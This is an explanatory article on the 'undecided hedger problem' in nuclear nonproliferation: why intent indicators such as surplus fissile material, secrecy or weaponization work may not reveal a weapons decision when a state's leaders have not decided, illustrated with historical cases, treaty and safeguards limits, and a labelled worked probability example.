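# The undecided hedger problem for inferring weapons intent

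## Nuclear latency, hedging and the search for intent

The undecided hedger problem is the difficulty of judging whether a state with civil nuclear technology means to build nuclear weapons when its leaders have not decided. Such leaders keep the ability to make a weapon and put off the choice, sometimes for decades. Intelligence agencies and inspectors tend to assume that the leaders have secretly chosen to build or have chosen not to, and their search for this hidden decision can go on for as long as the leaders remain undecided.

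### One set of machines, two products

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. One way to get it is to enrich uranium. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily, and a gas centrifuge raises that share by spinning a uranium gas at high speed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), power reactors typically run on uranium with less than 5 percent uranium-235, research reactors can use 20 percent, and weapons typically need about 90 percent. The same centrifuges can make all three. To make weapons material, an operator keeps feeding the enriched uranium back through them, and going from 20 or 60 percent to 90 takes relatively little further work.

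The other route is plutonium, which forms in a reactor's fuel as the reactor runs. Reprocessing chemically separates the plutonium from the spent fuel, and it can then go into fresh reactor fuel or into a bomb. A weapon needs little of either material by the standards of a power industry. Inspectors use a conservative estimate of 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for a first-generation weapon, according to *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, a Carnegie Endowment essay by Levite and Dalton (2026).

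Building a nuclear weapon requires producing fissile material and turning it into a working explosive device. The second step, called weaponization, can take much longer than the first. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran would need "probably less than one week" to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Three years earlier a State Department official had estimated that the weaponization steps would take about a year. Breakout time, the time needed to produce enough material for one bomb, gets most of the attention because outsiders can count centrifuges and kilograms of uranium far more easily than they can track a design team's work.

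Outsiders can't tell from either timeline whether a country intends to build a weapon, because a country that wants a secure fuel supply may buy the same equipment as one that wants a bomb. They therefore try to judge intent, and they rely on that judgment more as the timelines shorten. Levite and Dalton observe that once Iran was close enough to a bomb, the seriousness of the threat depended on how one judged its leaders' intentions.

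### Latency, hedging and the threshold

Levite and Dalton offer three terms for states that could build a nuclear weapon but have not. Nuclear latency is technical ability relevant to weapons that a state acquires through civil or other work, without a plan to create a weapons option. Nuclear hedging is deliberately developing the ability to build weapons while holding back from building them. The nuclear threshold is the most advanced form of hedging, in which a state could have a first device within roughly three to six months of deciding to make one. Levite and Dalton place all three on a scale that ends with a finished arsenal, and they call the times on it rough estimates.

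| Stage | Time to a weapon | What the state has |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | More than two years | General technical capacity, no weapons orientation |
| Hedging | More than six months | A deliberate and reversible option |
| Threshold | Three to six months | Programs for fissile material, basic weaponization and means of delivery |
| Device nearly ready | Weeks | Separate components for a crude first device |
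| Weapons almost ready | Hours to days | Fissile cores and explosive packages, kept apart |
| Deliverable weapons | None | Assembled warheads on missiles or other delivery systems |

They also compare developing nuclear capability to climbing a mountain. On the lower path, people out for a stroll mix with people bound for the summit, and an observer cannot tell them apart. The hedging state has reached the first cliffs with some climbing gear but has neither committed to the summit nor ruled it out.

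The scale assumes that capability and intent rise together, but Japan, one of their own examples, does not fit this pattern. By their account, Japan could probably develop weapons within months, yet there is little public evidence of active plans for a weapons option. It could build a weapon as quickly as a threshold state, but as far as the public record shows, its intent is that of a latent state. Whether a country counts as latent or hedging therefore depends on what its leaders want, which an inventory of its plants cannot establish.

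Much of the literature uses "latency" and "hedging" interchangeably, and people often loosely use "latent state" and "threshold state" to mean the same thing. Many South Korean politicians call for "nuclear latency," by which they mean the capability to develop weapons, but Levite and Dalton would call that hedging. In May 2025, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called Iran a threshold state based only on its 60 percent enrichment, whereas Levite and Dalton would also consider weaponization, delivery vehicles, military preparations and strategy.

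### The usual signs

An intent indicator is an observable fact, such as a purchase, a facility or a speech, that analysts use as evidence of what a state means to do. Five common kinds are nuclear material beyond civil need, secrecy, military involvement, weaponization work and leaders' statements.

Having more nuclear material than a state's reactors need is supposed to show that the material is not really for reactors. Enriching uranium above 20 percent, converting uranium or plutonium into metal and casting that metal all have few civil uses, and until the bombing of its plants in 2025 Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons that was enriching to 60 percent. Surplus material is a good indicator because it can be checked by comparing the stockpile with the fuel the reactors need. But it is evidence only against a purely civil program, because a state that wants the option of building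 a bomb has the same reason to stockpile as a state that wants a bomb.

Secrecy suggests that a government has something it is not entitled to have. The law article *What's Intent Got to Do With It?* lists "the presence of unmarked nuclear facilities" among the warning signs that US officials have cited. But states also hide things for other reasons. Levite and Dalton expect any government seeking the threshold to plan covertly to protect its progress from outsiders who would undo it, whether or not it ever intends to go further. *Iran's Nuclear Program* (Kerr 2009), a report to the US Congress, records Iran's objection that answering some of the inspectors' questions would expose conventional military and missile secrets.

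Military involvement in a nuclear program is supposed to show who will use its output. That is why the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programs, asked Iran in 2005 for access to certain military-owned workshops. But armed forces also have uses for nuclear technology other than bombs. Brazil's navy, for example, runs an enrichment plant meant to fuel both civil reactors and a submarine.

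Work on the explosive device itself has the fewest innocent explanations. It includes experiments that compress heavy metals with explosives, and "cold" tests, which fire a device without fissile material in it. Such work is strong evidence of an interest in bombs, but it does not settle whether anyone has decided to make them. South Africa and Brazil both prepared sites for nuclear tests. South Africa went on to acquire a handful of weapons, while Brazil never tested or acquired any and closed its site in 1990.

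Leaders' statements are the most direct evidence of intent and the easiest to fake. In February 2024 Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organization, compared the country's nuclear work to making the parts of a car, saying Iran had made the gearbox and the engine, each for its own purpose. This could be a boast about how close Iran was to a bomb or an assurance that nobody had put the parts together. Levite and Dalton add that leaders have reasons to mislead their own colleagues as well as foreigners, for example to gain leverage in bargaining or to placate domestic hawks. Some statements declare an intention to act only if something else happens. Saudi leaders, for example, have promised to match Iran if it acquires nuclear weapons. That promise may be sincere, but it is not evidence that they have already decided to build weapons.

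Analysts usually combine the signs. The best-known case is a 2005 State Department report on Iran, quoted at length in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). The State Department cited the breadth of Iran's work, nearly twenty years of secrecy, duplicate procurement channels, failures to report to inspectors and the lack of an economic case, and concluded that Iran was "pursuing an effort to manufacture nuclear weapons". This conclusion had some basis. In a 2007 estimate, US intelligence judged that Iranian military entities had worked on weapons under government direction until fall 2003, within the period the 2005 report mainly covered. But it also judged that the program had then stopped, and most of the items on the 2005 list would have looked much the same before and after the halt. Levite and Dalton regard single indicators as unreliable and propose a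 wider contextual test, the "5Cs", to read them together.

### What the treaty forbids and what inspectors check

Asking only whether a state has broken the rules does not avoid the question of intent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognizes five nuclear-weapon states and binds every other member "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them (text reprinted in International Peace Institute, 2010). The treaty does not define "manufacture".

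Negotiators argued at length over the word "manufacture", according to a post on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk (2008), and ended up with a set of tests named after William Foster, then director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Foster gave them to the Senate in July 1968. The United States thought a comprehensive definition was impossible, but facts showing that the purpose of an activity was to acquire an explosive device "would tend to show non-compliance". Building a prototype would count as manufacture, and so would making components that could have no other use. Enriching uranium and stockpiling fissile material for a peaceful program would not, provided that they were under safeguards, the IAEA's checks on nuclear material. Foster also listed research on plutonium metal for reactors as permitted, although metal production is now one of the activities that alarm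 analysts most.

Foster's tests still depend on judging a state's purpose. The arms control scholar Josef Goldblat has written that nobody has challenged them, yet the Congressional Research Service notes that experts disagree with the State Department's habit of inferring a violation from a state's apparent intentions. Both can be true, because people can easily agree that a prototype bomb proves its maker's purpose but disagree about whether secrecy and a weak business case do.

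The gap is deliberate. Levite and Dalton argue that governments would give up nuclear weapons only if they could keep an option for an extreme emergency. A Nuclear Policy 101 lecture (2021) adds that the negotiators recognized a right to peaceful nuclear energy, left that right largely undefined for the production of explosive material, and made withdrawal relatively easy. A member can leave on national security grounds with ninety days' notice, then use its legally acquired plants and material for weapons work. A threshold state needs three to six months to build a device, so if it began work on the day it gave notice, it could have one about when its obligations lapsed or up to about three months later.

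Safeguards do not close the gap either, because they check material. The IAEA verifies that a state's declarations of nuclear material and facilities are correct and complete, and that none of the material has gone to weapons. Its agreements also aim to detect undeclared activity, but its routine inspections cover declared sites. The Additional Protocol, which is optional, widens its access. The agency has little power over weapons research. Mohamed ElBaradei, then its director general, said in 2005 that it had no "all-encompassing mandate" to look for every computer study on weaponization, and he told its board a year later that "absent some nexus to nuclear material" its legal authority in this area was limited. Levite and Dalton point out that no other international body has a standing mandate for weaponization or delivery systems, though the UN Security Council can grant wider powers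 in a particular case. A state can thus build a threshold capability under inspection and then cite the inspectors' reports as proof that it did so lawfully.

### What a decision to build would look like

A decision to build is an authoritative choice by a state's leaders to produce nuclear weapons, as distinct from studying them or keeping the option open. Such a decision should leave distinctive evidence: an order from a person or body with the power to give it, a budget too large for paper studies and laboratory work, and a named organisation responsible for delivering a weapon on a schedule. A hedging state may also have a timetable, but one with no fixed start date.

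Official findings on Iran rely on this sort of evidence. The IAEA's final assessment of December 2015 found that before the end of 2003 Iran had "an organizational structure" suitable for coordinating work relevant to a nuclear device. US intelligence stated in 2025 that the supreme leader had "not reauthorized" the program he had suspended in 2003. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in March 2026 that his agency had no information in June 2025 pointing to a "structured systematic" program to build a weapon. All three findings concern authority or organisation, though by June 2025 Iran held a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

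Levite and Dalton warn that nuclear work can advance ahead of any formal decision, that leaders may decide tacitly to avoid a backlash, and that technical staff may go further than officials know. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but, on their reading, did not decide to manufacture weapons until the late 1980s or early 1990s. If so, for well over a decade an observer would have been wrong to infer from the explosion that India had ordered an arsenal.

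India was not unusual in waiting. Levite and Dalton list twenty-one states that explored nuclear weapons and do not have them, and in most of the historical cases, leaders who considered crossing the nuclear threshold, or took first steps toward it, eventually gave up. Some of those governments had surely made up their minds at some point. Others may only have wanted to be able to choose later, and they could have shown several of the five signs at once while they waited. If their leaders had not ordered a weapon, it is not obvious what those signs were evidence of.

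## The argument that there may be no decision to find

One answer is that the signs were evidence of hedging and of nothing beyond it. Several writers on proliferation have defended parts of this answer, and together their claims form an argument in four steps:

1. Analysts treat intent indicators as traces of a decision. They see surplus plutonium or a hidden workshop and reason back to leaders who have chosen to build and are concealing the choice.
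2. Hedging leaves many of the same traces, from surplus material to secrecy.
3. The leaders of many hedging states have not decided whether to build.
4. The traces therefore do not reveal a hidden plan, and collecting more of them will not reveal one either.

Even careful analysts with good sources can make this mistake. An agency could photograph every plant and count every kilogram correctly, yet still attribute what it saw to a decision that nobody had made.

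### Misjudged programs

The case that analysts have gone wrong in this way comes mainly from Ariel Levite, who co-authored the threshold scale and is a former senior policy official at the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission. *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* (2019) asks why so few of the states widely believed to be seeking nuclear weapons ever acquired them. Levite argued that intelligence agencies, and many scholars since, saw an intent to acquire weapons in states that had little or no real desire for them. They made this mistake, in his view, because they did not seriously consider that nuclear work might have another motive, even when it looked unmistakably aimed at a bomb. He argued that most of these other motives fall far short of a determination to get the weapons.

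The mistake also spread into research. Scholars used such estimates to classify states as nuclear aspirants, then used that classification to build theories of why states want nuclear weapons. If some of those states never wanted a bomb, the theories explain a desire those states did not have.

A government may also do work that looks like a bomb program to get something from an ally. Levite and Dalton give the example of Sweden, which gained civil nuclear cooperation and a tacit promise of protection from the United States while it was exploring nuclear weapons in the 1950s. Italy drew Washington's attention to its joint weapons work with France and Germany, and eventually got a part in NATO's nuclear sharing arrangement in return for dropping out. Levite and Dalton suggest that leaders who dislike nuclear weapons may move toward the bomb so that an ally will reward them for stopping. Such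 a government wants outsiders to notice the work and conclude that it plans to build a bomb.

In *Never Say Never Again* (2002), Levite tried to explain why the dozens of nuclear-armed states that forecasters expected in the 1960s never appeared. He identified hedging as a national strategy between pursuing weapons and rolling back a program. He gave the United States most of the credit for the outcome because it had created a political climate that encouraged governments to give up weapons programs or hold them back, but he warned that some of those governments might yet change course. He concluded that the key component of a nonproliferation strategy is buying time.

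These two works are in some tension. If American pressure changed governments' minds, then at least some of them had wanted the bomb, and the analysts who ascribed that intent to them were right at the time. The small number of nuclear-armed states is equally consistent with governments never having wanted the bomb, so we can't use it to tell which explanation is correct. The two works are easier to reconcile if many of the governments were undecided. American pressure could then have kept them from deciding to build a weapon. Buying time would also be good advice, since an undecided government may find after ten years that it doesn't need a weapon, though delay is worth much less against a government determined to build one.

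### Intentions taken as given

Before analysts had many nuclear hedgers to study, they already assumed that a plan existed and that their job was to find it. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter of the CIA history *Watching the Bear*, Raymond Garthoff writes that the Americans who estimated Soviet intentions after 1945 assumed, without saying so, that those intentions were already settled. With rare exceptions, they did not consider that the intentions might depend on events, or might partly be a reaction to American policy, including policy based on their own estimates.

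For example, in November 1950 the CIA drafted its first national estimate of Soviet capabilities and intentions. It warned that Soviet leaders might deliberately provoke a general war when their relative strength peaked, in about 1952. The drafters added that the point at which those leaders would decide on war "is not now determinable by Intelligence" and promised further reports, evidently expecting that better information would supply the date. A month later another estimate held that nobody could disregard the possibility that Moscow had already decided. In January 1952 the agencies finally judged, cautiously, that a deliberate Soviet war was unlikely that year. Meanwhile, a parallel series of worst-case estimates of Soviet strength usually looked one and a half to two years ahead, and the date kept moving as the years passed.

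In that November sentence, the drafters asked when Soviet leaders would decide on war and did not allow for the possibility that they never would. A similar assumption could shape how analysts read a single piece of evidence. In 1958 and 1959 the Soviet Union stopped testing its intercontinental missile for a long period. Analysts at the CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the missile had unsolved problems. The Air Force took the pause to mean that the missile had no problems and that the Soviets were already deploying it rapidly. A December 1957 estimate had allowed for up to 500 deployed missiles by mid-1961, but the actual number in 1961 was four.

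Garthoff also blames a shortage of information and a preference for worst cases, so taking intentions as given was only one cause among several. He was also writing about a rival superpower's war plans rather than nuclear hedging. His chapter is good evidence that capable analysts can assume a fixed plan for years without noticing that they are doing so, but the claim that they did this with nuclear hedgers still rests mostly on Levite.

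### Secrets and mysteries

Satellite photographs ended the argument about Soviet missiles because the missiles could be counted. Writers on intelligence call a fact like the number of missiles a secret. In a 1994 essay, Joseph Nye, who chaired the US National Intelligence Council in the 1990s, distinguished secrets, which a spy can steal or a sensor can detect, from mysteries, which are questions nobody can yet answer. Whether Boris Yeltsin would be able to control Russian inflation a year later was a mystery, and no spy could steal the answer from him because he did not know it. Gregory Treverton, who later held the same post as Nye, contrasts mysteries with puzzles, which a missing piece of information would solve.

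A concealed builder's decision is a secret that an agency with the right source could learn, because somebody has made it and other people are carrying it out. An undecided hedger's eventual choice is a mystery, because nobody has made it yet. The political scientist Alex Bollfrass writes in Good Authority that a list of a country's technologies and materials is enough to estimate its ability to build weapons, but that whether it wants to build them, and how fast, "might not even be known to its leaders."

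Bollfrass allows for the case in which leaders have made no decision. Other writers make a weaker claim that is easy to confuse with this one. In an article on Iran's "nuclear ambivalence," Patrick Disney argues that the civil and military uses of nuclear technology cannot be separated, so nobody can know a potential proliferator's "true" intentions with certainty. That could be true even if the leaders had decided long ago and were hiding it well.

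However, part of the mystery is a secret, because whether a state's leaders have made a decision yet is a fact about the present. An agency with access to their meetings could learn that they had discussed the matter and put it off. It could only forecast what they will choose later, and the leaders themselves may not predict that well. A government creates confusion when it asks its agencies whether another state "intends" to build, because the word covers both an order that leaders may already have given and a choice that they may make in five years.

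Arguing about intent anyway makes enforcement harder. Acton (2009), in *The Problem with Nuclear Mind Reading*, points out that the IAEA attaches importance to a state's intentions although its investigators do not and cannot assess them. Debates over enforcement then descend into "irresolvable arguments about ambiguous activities," which makes decisive action less likely and weakens the credibility of the whole system. This problem would exist even if every state had a settled plan, but it is worse when leaders are undecided, because neither side could ever produce a document that proved it right.

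### Four ways of being undecided

Leaders can be undecided in at least four ways, and a perfectly placed informant would send home a different report in each case.

In the simplest case, leaders deliberately leave the question open. Levite and Dalton think this is much of the appeal of threshold status, which lets leaders put off a fateful choice, retreat without losing face, and avoid settling far in advance whether and when to go on. By their account, Taiwanese officials were quite explicit early in their program, in the 1970s and 1980s, that threshold status was the aim. Other governments may set out to build a bomb, then settle for the option of building one when opponents at home or abroad push back. In these cases, the informant would report a real decision to wait.

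In other cases, individual leaders have made up their minds but disagree. Levite and Dalton caution that a leadership "may not be entirely consistent, decisive, unified, or explicit" about what its program is for. An inconsistent leadership changes its aim from year to year, and a new government may change the program's purpose altogether during the decades it lasts. An indecisive leadership has no aim to discover, a divided one has several, and an inexplicit one may have an aim that no document records. Division is perhaps the most misleading of these, because a hawk recruited by an intelligence agency will honestly describe a plan to build the bomb, while a dove will just as honestly deny it. The policy they share may be a truce between them. Pilat's *Exploring Nuclear Latency* summarizes a 2014 workshop at which one participant described Iran's position in roughly these terms.

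A state may also be undecided because nobody has asked whether to build a bomb. Engineers, utilities and ministries can each have their own reasons for wanting a reprocessing plant, and a country can acquire most of what a bomb requires without any official putting the choice to the head of government. Its leaders may not know how close they are. Levite and Dalton note that scientists inside a program sometimes mislead their superiors about how fast the work is going, as Iraqi scientists appear to have done when they promised Saddam Hussein faster progress than was technically feasible. A state where nobody has asked is only latent, but it becomes a hedger once some official protects a plant because of its value for weapons, even if the head of government has never thought about it. An informant in a country where nobody has decided would have no decision to report, and an analyst who was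 already suspicious could easily mistake that for good security.

Finally, leaders may not want to build a weapon now but have decided to build one if a neighbor tests one or an ally withdraws its protection. Whether such leaders are undecided depends on what a conditional intention is.

### "We would build if abandoned"

A minister who says "we would build if our ally abandoned us" could be describing a plan, meaning that the leaders have already decided to build if the alliance ends. He could also be forecasting that the government, which has not properly considered the matter, would choose to build in such a crisis. Or he could be making a threat to keep the ally from leaving, which he may or may not be willing to carry out.

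The philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention helps to separate these. On his view, someone who intends to do something has settled the question of whether to do it. They begin working out how, and they do not reopen the question without good reason. By this test the minister's plan is already an intention, even with its "if". The philosopher Luca Ferrero has argued that most intentions rest on background conditions that people never spell out. For example, a person who intends to take the train tomorrow does so on the understanding that trains will be running. The US Supreme Court faced the same question in *Holloway v. United States* (1999) and ruled that a carjacker who was ready to kill only if the driver resisted had the intent to kill or seriously harm that the law required.

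The forecast fails Bratman's test because the deliberation has not happened yet. The minister is predicting his own government's behavior much as a foreign analyst would, with better access but more reason to see that government favorably. The threat may express a plan or be a bluff, and the wording would be the same in either case.

A conditional plan to build weapons is an intention but not a decision to build, since the leaders have not chosen to produce weapons under present conditions. A state with such a plan still counts as an undecided hedger, although it is the least undecided kind. An analyst might find evidence of the plan, such as contingency orders, a schedule that starts from the triggering event, or an official whose job is to declare that the event has occurred.

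Most real conditions are vaguer than this. "Abandoned" might mean the end of a treaty, the withdrawal of troops or a hostile remark by a president. Somebody will have to judge whether the ally has really gone, and in practice that judgment will be most of the decision. A government can therefore be sincere in its conditional intention and still leave the hard part of the decision for later.

Outsiders can also bring the condition about. Levite and Dalton describe governments that use a threshold capability to protect their nuclear program, by threatening to go further if anyone attacks it. Suppose that analysts mistake this conditional threat for a settled plan, and their government bombs the plants. The hedger's leaders now have the reason they said would move them to build, and if they do, the analysts will appear to have been right all along. Garthoff's estimators overlooked the possibility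 that an estimate may help produce the threat. Levite and Dalton also see a danger in the opposite mistake, because a hedger that outsiders dismiss may step up its work to make the option believable.

### What a sign is worth: an example with invented numbers

The following example uses invented figures to show how to estimate how much an intent indicator proves if undecided hedgers are common.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases of states with advanced nuclear technology, the state is a concealed builder in 100, an undecided hedger in 500 and a settled abstainer in 400. In this example, a sign such as a stockpile of enriched uranium larger than the state's reactors need appears in 90 percent of the builders, 70 percent of the undecided hedgers and 5 percent of the abstainers. That makes 460 cases with the sign: 90 builders, 350 undecided hedgers and 20 abstainers. An analyst who sees the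 sign should raise the chance of a builder from 10 percent to about 20 percent (90 in 460), but the state is still most probably undecided.

A second analyst has the same information but recognizes only two kinds of state, those that have decided to build and those that have decided not to. This analyst compares 90 builders with 20 abstainers and puts the chance of a builder at 90 in 110, or about 82 percent. Both analysts have counted the uranium and done the arithmetic correctly, so the whole difference between 20 and 82 percent comes from leaving out the undecided states.

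Next, suppose a more specific sign turns up, perhaps work on the explosive device itself. It appears in 80 percent of builders, 20 percent of undecided hedgers and 1 percent of abstainers, whether or not the first sign was present.

| | Concealed builder | Undecided hedger | Settled abstainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Chance of showing the first sign | 90% | 70% | 5% |
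| Probability after the first sign | 20% | 76% | 4% |
| Chance of showing the second sign | 80% | 20% | 1% |
| Probability after both signs | 51% | 49% | 0.1% |

The second sign is four times as common among builders as among undecided hedgers, but for an analyst who allows for undecided hedgers, it raises the chance that the state is a builder to only about 51 percent. An analyst who recognizes only two kinds of state is by now more than 99 percent certain that it is a builder. Someone choosing between bombing a plant and negotiating over it would want to know which analyst wrote the estimate.

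More signs of the first type would not help much, because each is only slightly more common among builders than among undecided hedgers, 90 percent against 70. Starting from these figures, an analyst would need seven independent signs of that strength to judge a builder more likely than an undecided hedger, and nineteen to be 95 percent sure. Real signs are rarely independent. A secret purchasing network, an undeclared workshop and an incomplete report to inspectors may all come from one choice to hide a program, and an analyst who treated them as three independent signs would then be counting the same evidence three times.

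Some evidence distinguishes abstainers from hedgers and builders, but not hedgers from builders. Bollfrass found that intelligence analysts learned a good deal from the restrictions that governments refused to accept, because a refusal suggested that the government wanted to keep an option open. This inference is sensible, but it can't show more than hedging, because a government that has decided to build and one that wants to be able to decide later would both refuse.

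Collecting more intelligence can still help. The second sign raised the estimated chance of a builder from 20 to 51 percent, and if the agency could be sure that no such work was going on, the chance would fall to about 6 percent. Signs of a decision to build, such as an order or a production budget, would be even rarer among undecided hedgers, and so more revealing. But the most revealing signs are also the hardest to see. According to Pilat's summary, the participants in the 2014 workshop regarded a state's capabilities for weaponization, delivery and support as an indicator of intent with "low visibility and high ambiguity." If an agency finds no order to build, the leaders may be undecided, or they may be hiding the order well.

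The starting share of undecided hedgers matters more than any of this. If they made up 10 percent of the cases instead of 50, and abstainers 80 percent, the first sign alone would put the chance of a builder at 45 percent, and a suspicious reading of the evidence would be much easier to defend. Levite's work suggests that the share is large, but he gives no number, and the archives may mislead in either direction. Leaders who decide tacitly leave no order behind, so a historian could take them for undecided. Leaders who only wanted the option may have left papers full of bomb designs, so a historian could take them for builders. Any estimate of the share has to come from the histories of particular states and allow for both errors.

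## Three rival views of a hedging state's intent

Many people who study proliferation doubt that undecided hedgers are common, or that their indecision matters. Some suspect that the leaders of a hedging state have secretly decided to build a weapon. Others treat hedging as an intention in its own right, which outsiders can detect and act on. Still others would rather plan around what a state can do, because its leaders could change their minds overnight.

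### A hidden decision

A government that has decided to build a bomb, and expects other countries to attack its plants if they find out, has a strong reason to look undecided. It would stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accept inspections, explain each plant as part of a power program and deny that anyone had ordered a weapon. A hedging government would do the same things, so appearing to hedge may be a builder's best disguise. Leaders who never seem to make up their minds may have already decided to build and be hiding it well.

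The political scientist Vipin Narang gives reasons to expect governments of this kind. Most earlier work had asked why states want nuclear weapons, but in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017) Narang asked how they try to get them. He identified four strategies (hedging, sprinting, sheltered pursuit and hiding), which he developed further in *Seeking the Bomb* (2022). A sprinter, such as the United States or the Soviet Union, builds as fast as it can because nobody can stop it. A state in sheltered pursuit has the backing of a major power that needs its help with something else, as Pakistan did after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. A hider has neither advantage and builds in secret.

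*Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw 2022), a review of Narang's book, explains why he expects many future seekers of nuclear weapons to hide their programs. Most states that might want a bomb today are vulnerable to attack or economic pressure, and a hider expects "a violent fate if discovered." If Narang is right, governments that have decided to build a bomb will work hard to look as if they haven't, and a clean inspection record offers little reassurance.

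South Africa shows that a government can cancel a nuclear test and still acquire weapons in secret. In 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States discovered that it was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert and pressed it to stop. It did not use the site, but according to Levite and Dalton, it then secretly passed through the threshold and acquired a handful of weapons. Outsiders had no confirmation until 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built the bombs and already dismantled them. Anyone who had taken the cancelled test as a sign of restraint would have been wrong for years.

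Iraq, a member of the treaty, is another example. Ford (2024) recalls in *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* that inspections after the 1991 Gulf War revealed the surprising extent of Saddam Hussein's weapons program. Failing to detect a state that is building nuclear weapons can also do lasting harm, because governments rarely give the weapons up. Matthew Fuhrmann notes in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* that South Africa is the only country to have fully dismantled bombs it built itself.

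Those who stress undecided states reply that perfect concealment can't count as evidence. If a builder copies a hedger exactly, an analyst is equally likely to see the same evidence from either, so that evidence should not change the analyst's estimate of which one the state is. Failing to find an order to build can't raise the chance that the state is a builder, and if concealment sometimes fails, searching hard and finding nothing should lower it.

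Concealment often fails, at least partly. The superpowers found the Kalahari test site before South Africa had produced any highly enriched uranium, and Fuhrmann reports that Washington knew about Iran's enrichment plant at Qom three years before revealing it in 2009. But the South African case is only partly reassuring, since foreign governments saw the site and still had no confirmation of the bombs.

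The passage of time is better evidence. If a state has had the material and skills to build a bomb within months, but has gone thirty years without producing a known weapon, it is hard to argue that its leaders decided long ago to build one, unless the state has hidden finished weapons. A suspicion of hidden intent is more plausible when a program is young and still lacks something it needs.

Levite and Dalton's lists give a rough idea of how common builders have been. Excluding the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognizes and the three former Soviet republics that inherited weapons and gave them up, twenty-six states explored or acquired nuclear weapons. Levite and Dalton name seven of these, about a quarter, as having gone on to seek actual weapons. India, North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa got them, Israel is assumed to have, and others halted Iraq and Iran.

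The true share could well be higher. Libya, for example, is listed only as an explorer, yet it installed centrifuges and moved them to another site in 2002 because it feared a preventive strike. Even so, most of the twenty-six were concealed builders only if at least seven of the other nineteen made decisions to build that Levite and Dalton did not count.

### Hedging as an intention in its own right

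Levite and Dalton would object to calling a threshold state simply undecided, because they define the threshold as a "willful pursuit" of an option to acquire nuclear weapons. They expect every threshold state to have four things:

- an intention, perhaps not fully articulated, to reach the threshold and at least for now to go no further
- a program to acquire the necessary technical and military capabilities
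- a plan for turning those capabilities into weapons quickly if leaders decide to
- an idea of how to use its threshold status for political or strategic gain

An analyst could find evidence of all four without learning whether the leaders will ever build a weapon. On this view, analysts are right to look for a decision, but they can only hope to find the decision to have the option of building one.

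Narang goes further and divides hedgers into three types. According to Shaw, Narang sorts them by asking a series of questions. If a state faces no acute security threat, Narang expects technical hedging. If it does face one, he expects insurance hedging when a great power has given it a formal security guarantee. Without a guarantee, he expects hard hedging unless there is a political consensus at home for acquiring nuclear weapons, in which case the state stops hedging and begins to sprint, shelter or hide. The examples in the table come from MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*.

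| Variety | Attitude to the bomb, in Narang's words | What would have to change before it built one | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical hedging | "explicitly not now, but implicitly not never" | It faces an acute threat without a protector, and reaches a consensus at home | Argentina, Brazil |
| Insurance hedging | "explicitly not now, but explicitly in the future if X happens" | It loses its protector, and reaches a consensus at home | Japan, Germany |
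| Hard hedging | "explicitly not now, but explicitly not never" | It reaches a consensus at home | Sweden, Switzerland |

The third column follows from the order of the questions. Analysts can answer most of these questions without a source in the cabinet, because security treaties are usually public, as are many political arguments about the bomb. With this scheme, they also know to watch the alliance for an insurance hedger and domestic politics for a hard hedger.

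These varieties of hedging correspond to some of the ways of being undecided described earlier. An insurance hedger has something like a conditional intention, and a hard hedger has leaders or parties who disagree. Narang's account therefore conflicts less with the undecided hedger argument than it seems to, although readers differ about this. Shaw describes hedgers as states that have not yet decided to build, whereas a review from NDU Press (2024) describes Narang's theory as starting with a state that has already decided to develop nuclear weapons. If the review is right, every hedger is a slow builder. Narang's own comments support Shaw's reading. In the MIT article he complains that research on proliferation leaves out states that "don't know if they want it yet."

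Bowen, Esfandiary and Moran (2016), in *The Nature of Nuclear Hedging*, propose that analysts identify hedging by using three indicators together: technical nuclear development, the national narrative about nuclear technology, and nuclear diplomacy. An analyst would ask whether civil needs explain the plants, what leaders tell their own public the program is for, and what limits the government accepts or refuses in negotiations. The narrative and diplomacy can help when the technical evidence is ambiguous. For instance, a government that has taught its voters to see enrichment as a national right will find enrichment harder to give up.

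Such indicators did not settle what Argentina had wanted. In November 1983 the head of its atomic energy commission announced that it had enriched uranium at a pilot plant. It did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1995, and its air force fought to keep a ballistic missile called the Condor-2 when President Menem tried to cancel it. The notes to Bowen, Esfandiary and Moran's chapter record the views of two specialists who still disagreed about Argentina's intent after it had joined the treaty. Julio Carasales called Argentina the "so-called proliferator that wasn't," while Aaron Karp argued that the air force's attachment to the missile made no sense if the weapons program was an illusion.

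Levite and Dalton's "5Cs" are a more detailed test that came out of an earlier Carnegie project on separating civil from military nuclear work. Analysts using it start from what a weapon requires and work backward to see what the state still lacks, whereas they usually start from a suspicious activity and ask where it might lead. The following steps apply the test to an invented country that has one power reactor and is building an enrichment plant.

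1. Correctness: Inspectors check that what the country has declared is accurate. If it reports two tonnes of low-enriched uranium, they measure the material and confirm the amount and the enrichment level.
2. Completeness: They look for things the country should have declared and did not, such as a second centrifuge hall.
3. Compatibility: Analysts compare the scale, sequence and justification of each activity with its stated purpose. A plant big enough to fuel ten reactors would fare badly if the country had no plans for a second one.
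4. Cohesion: They ask whether separate activities fit together as a known route to a weapon. The country might have an innocent explanation for its enrichment plant, another for a workshop that makes uranium metal, and another for its tests with high explosives, but the combination is what a bomb program would need.
5. Consistency: They ask whether the program has the usual features of civil nuclear work, such as safety rules, security, environmental protection and arrangements for liability. A power company would normally have all of these, so their absence is a warning.

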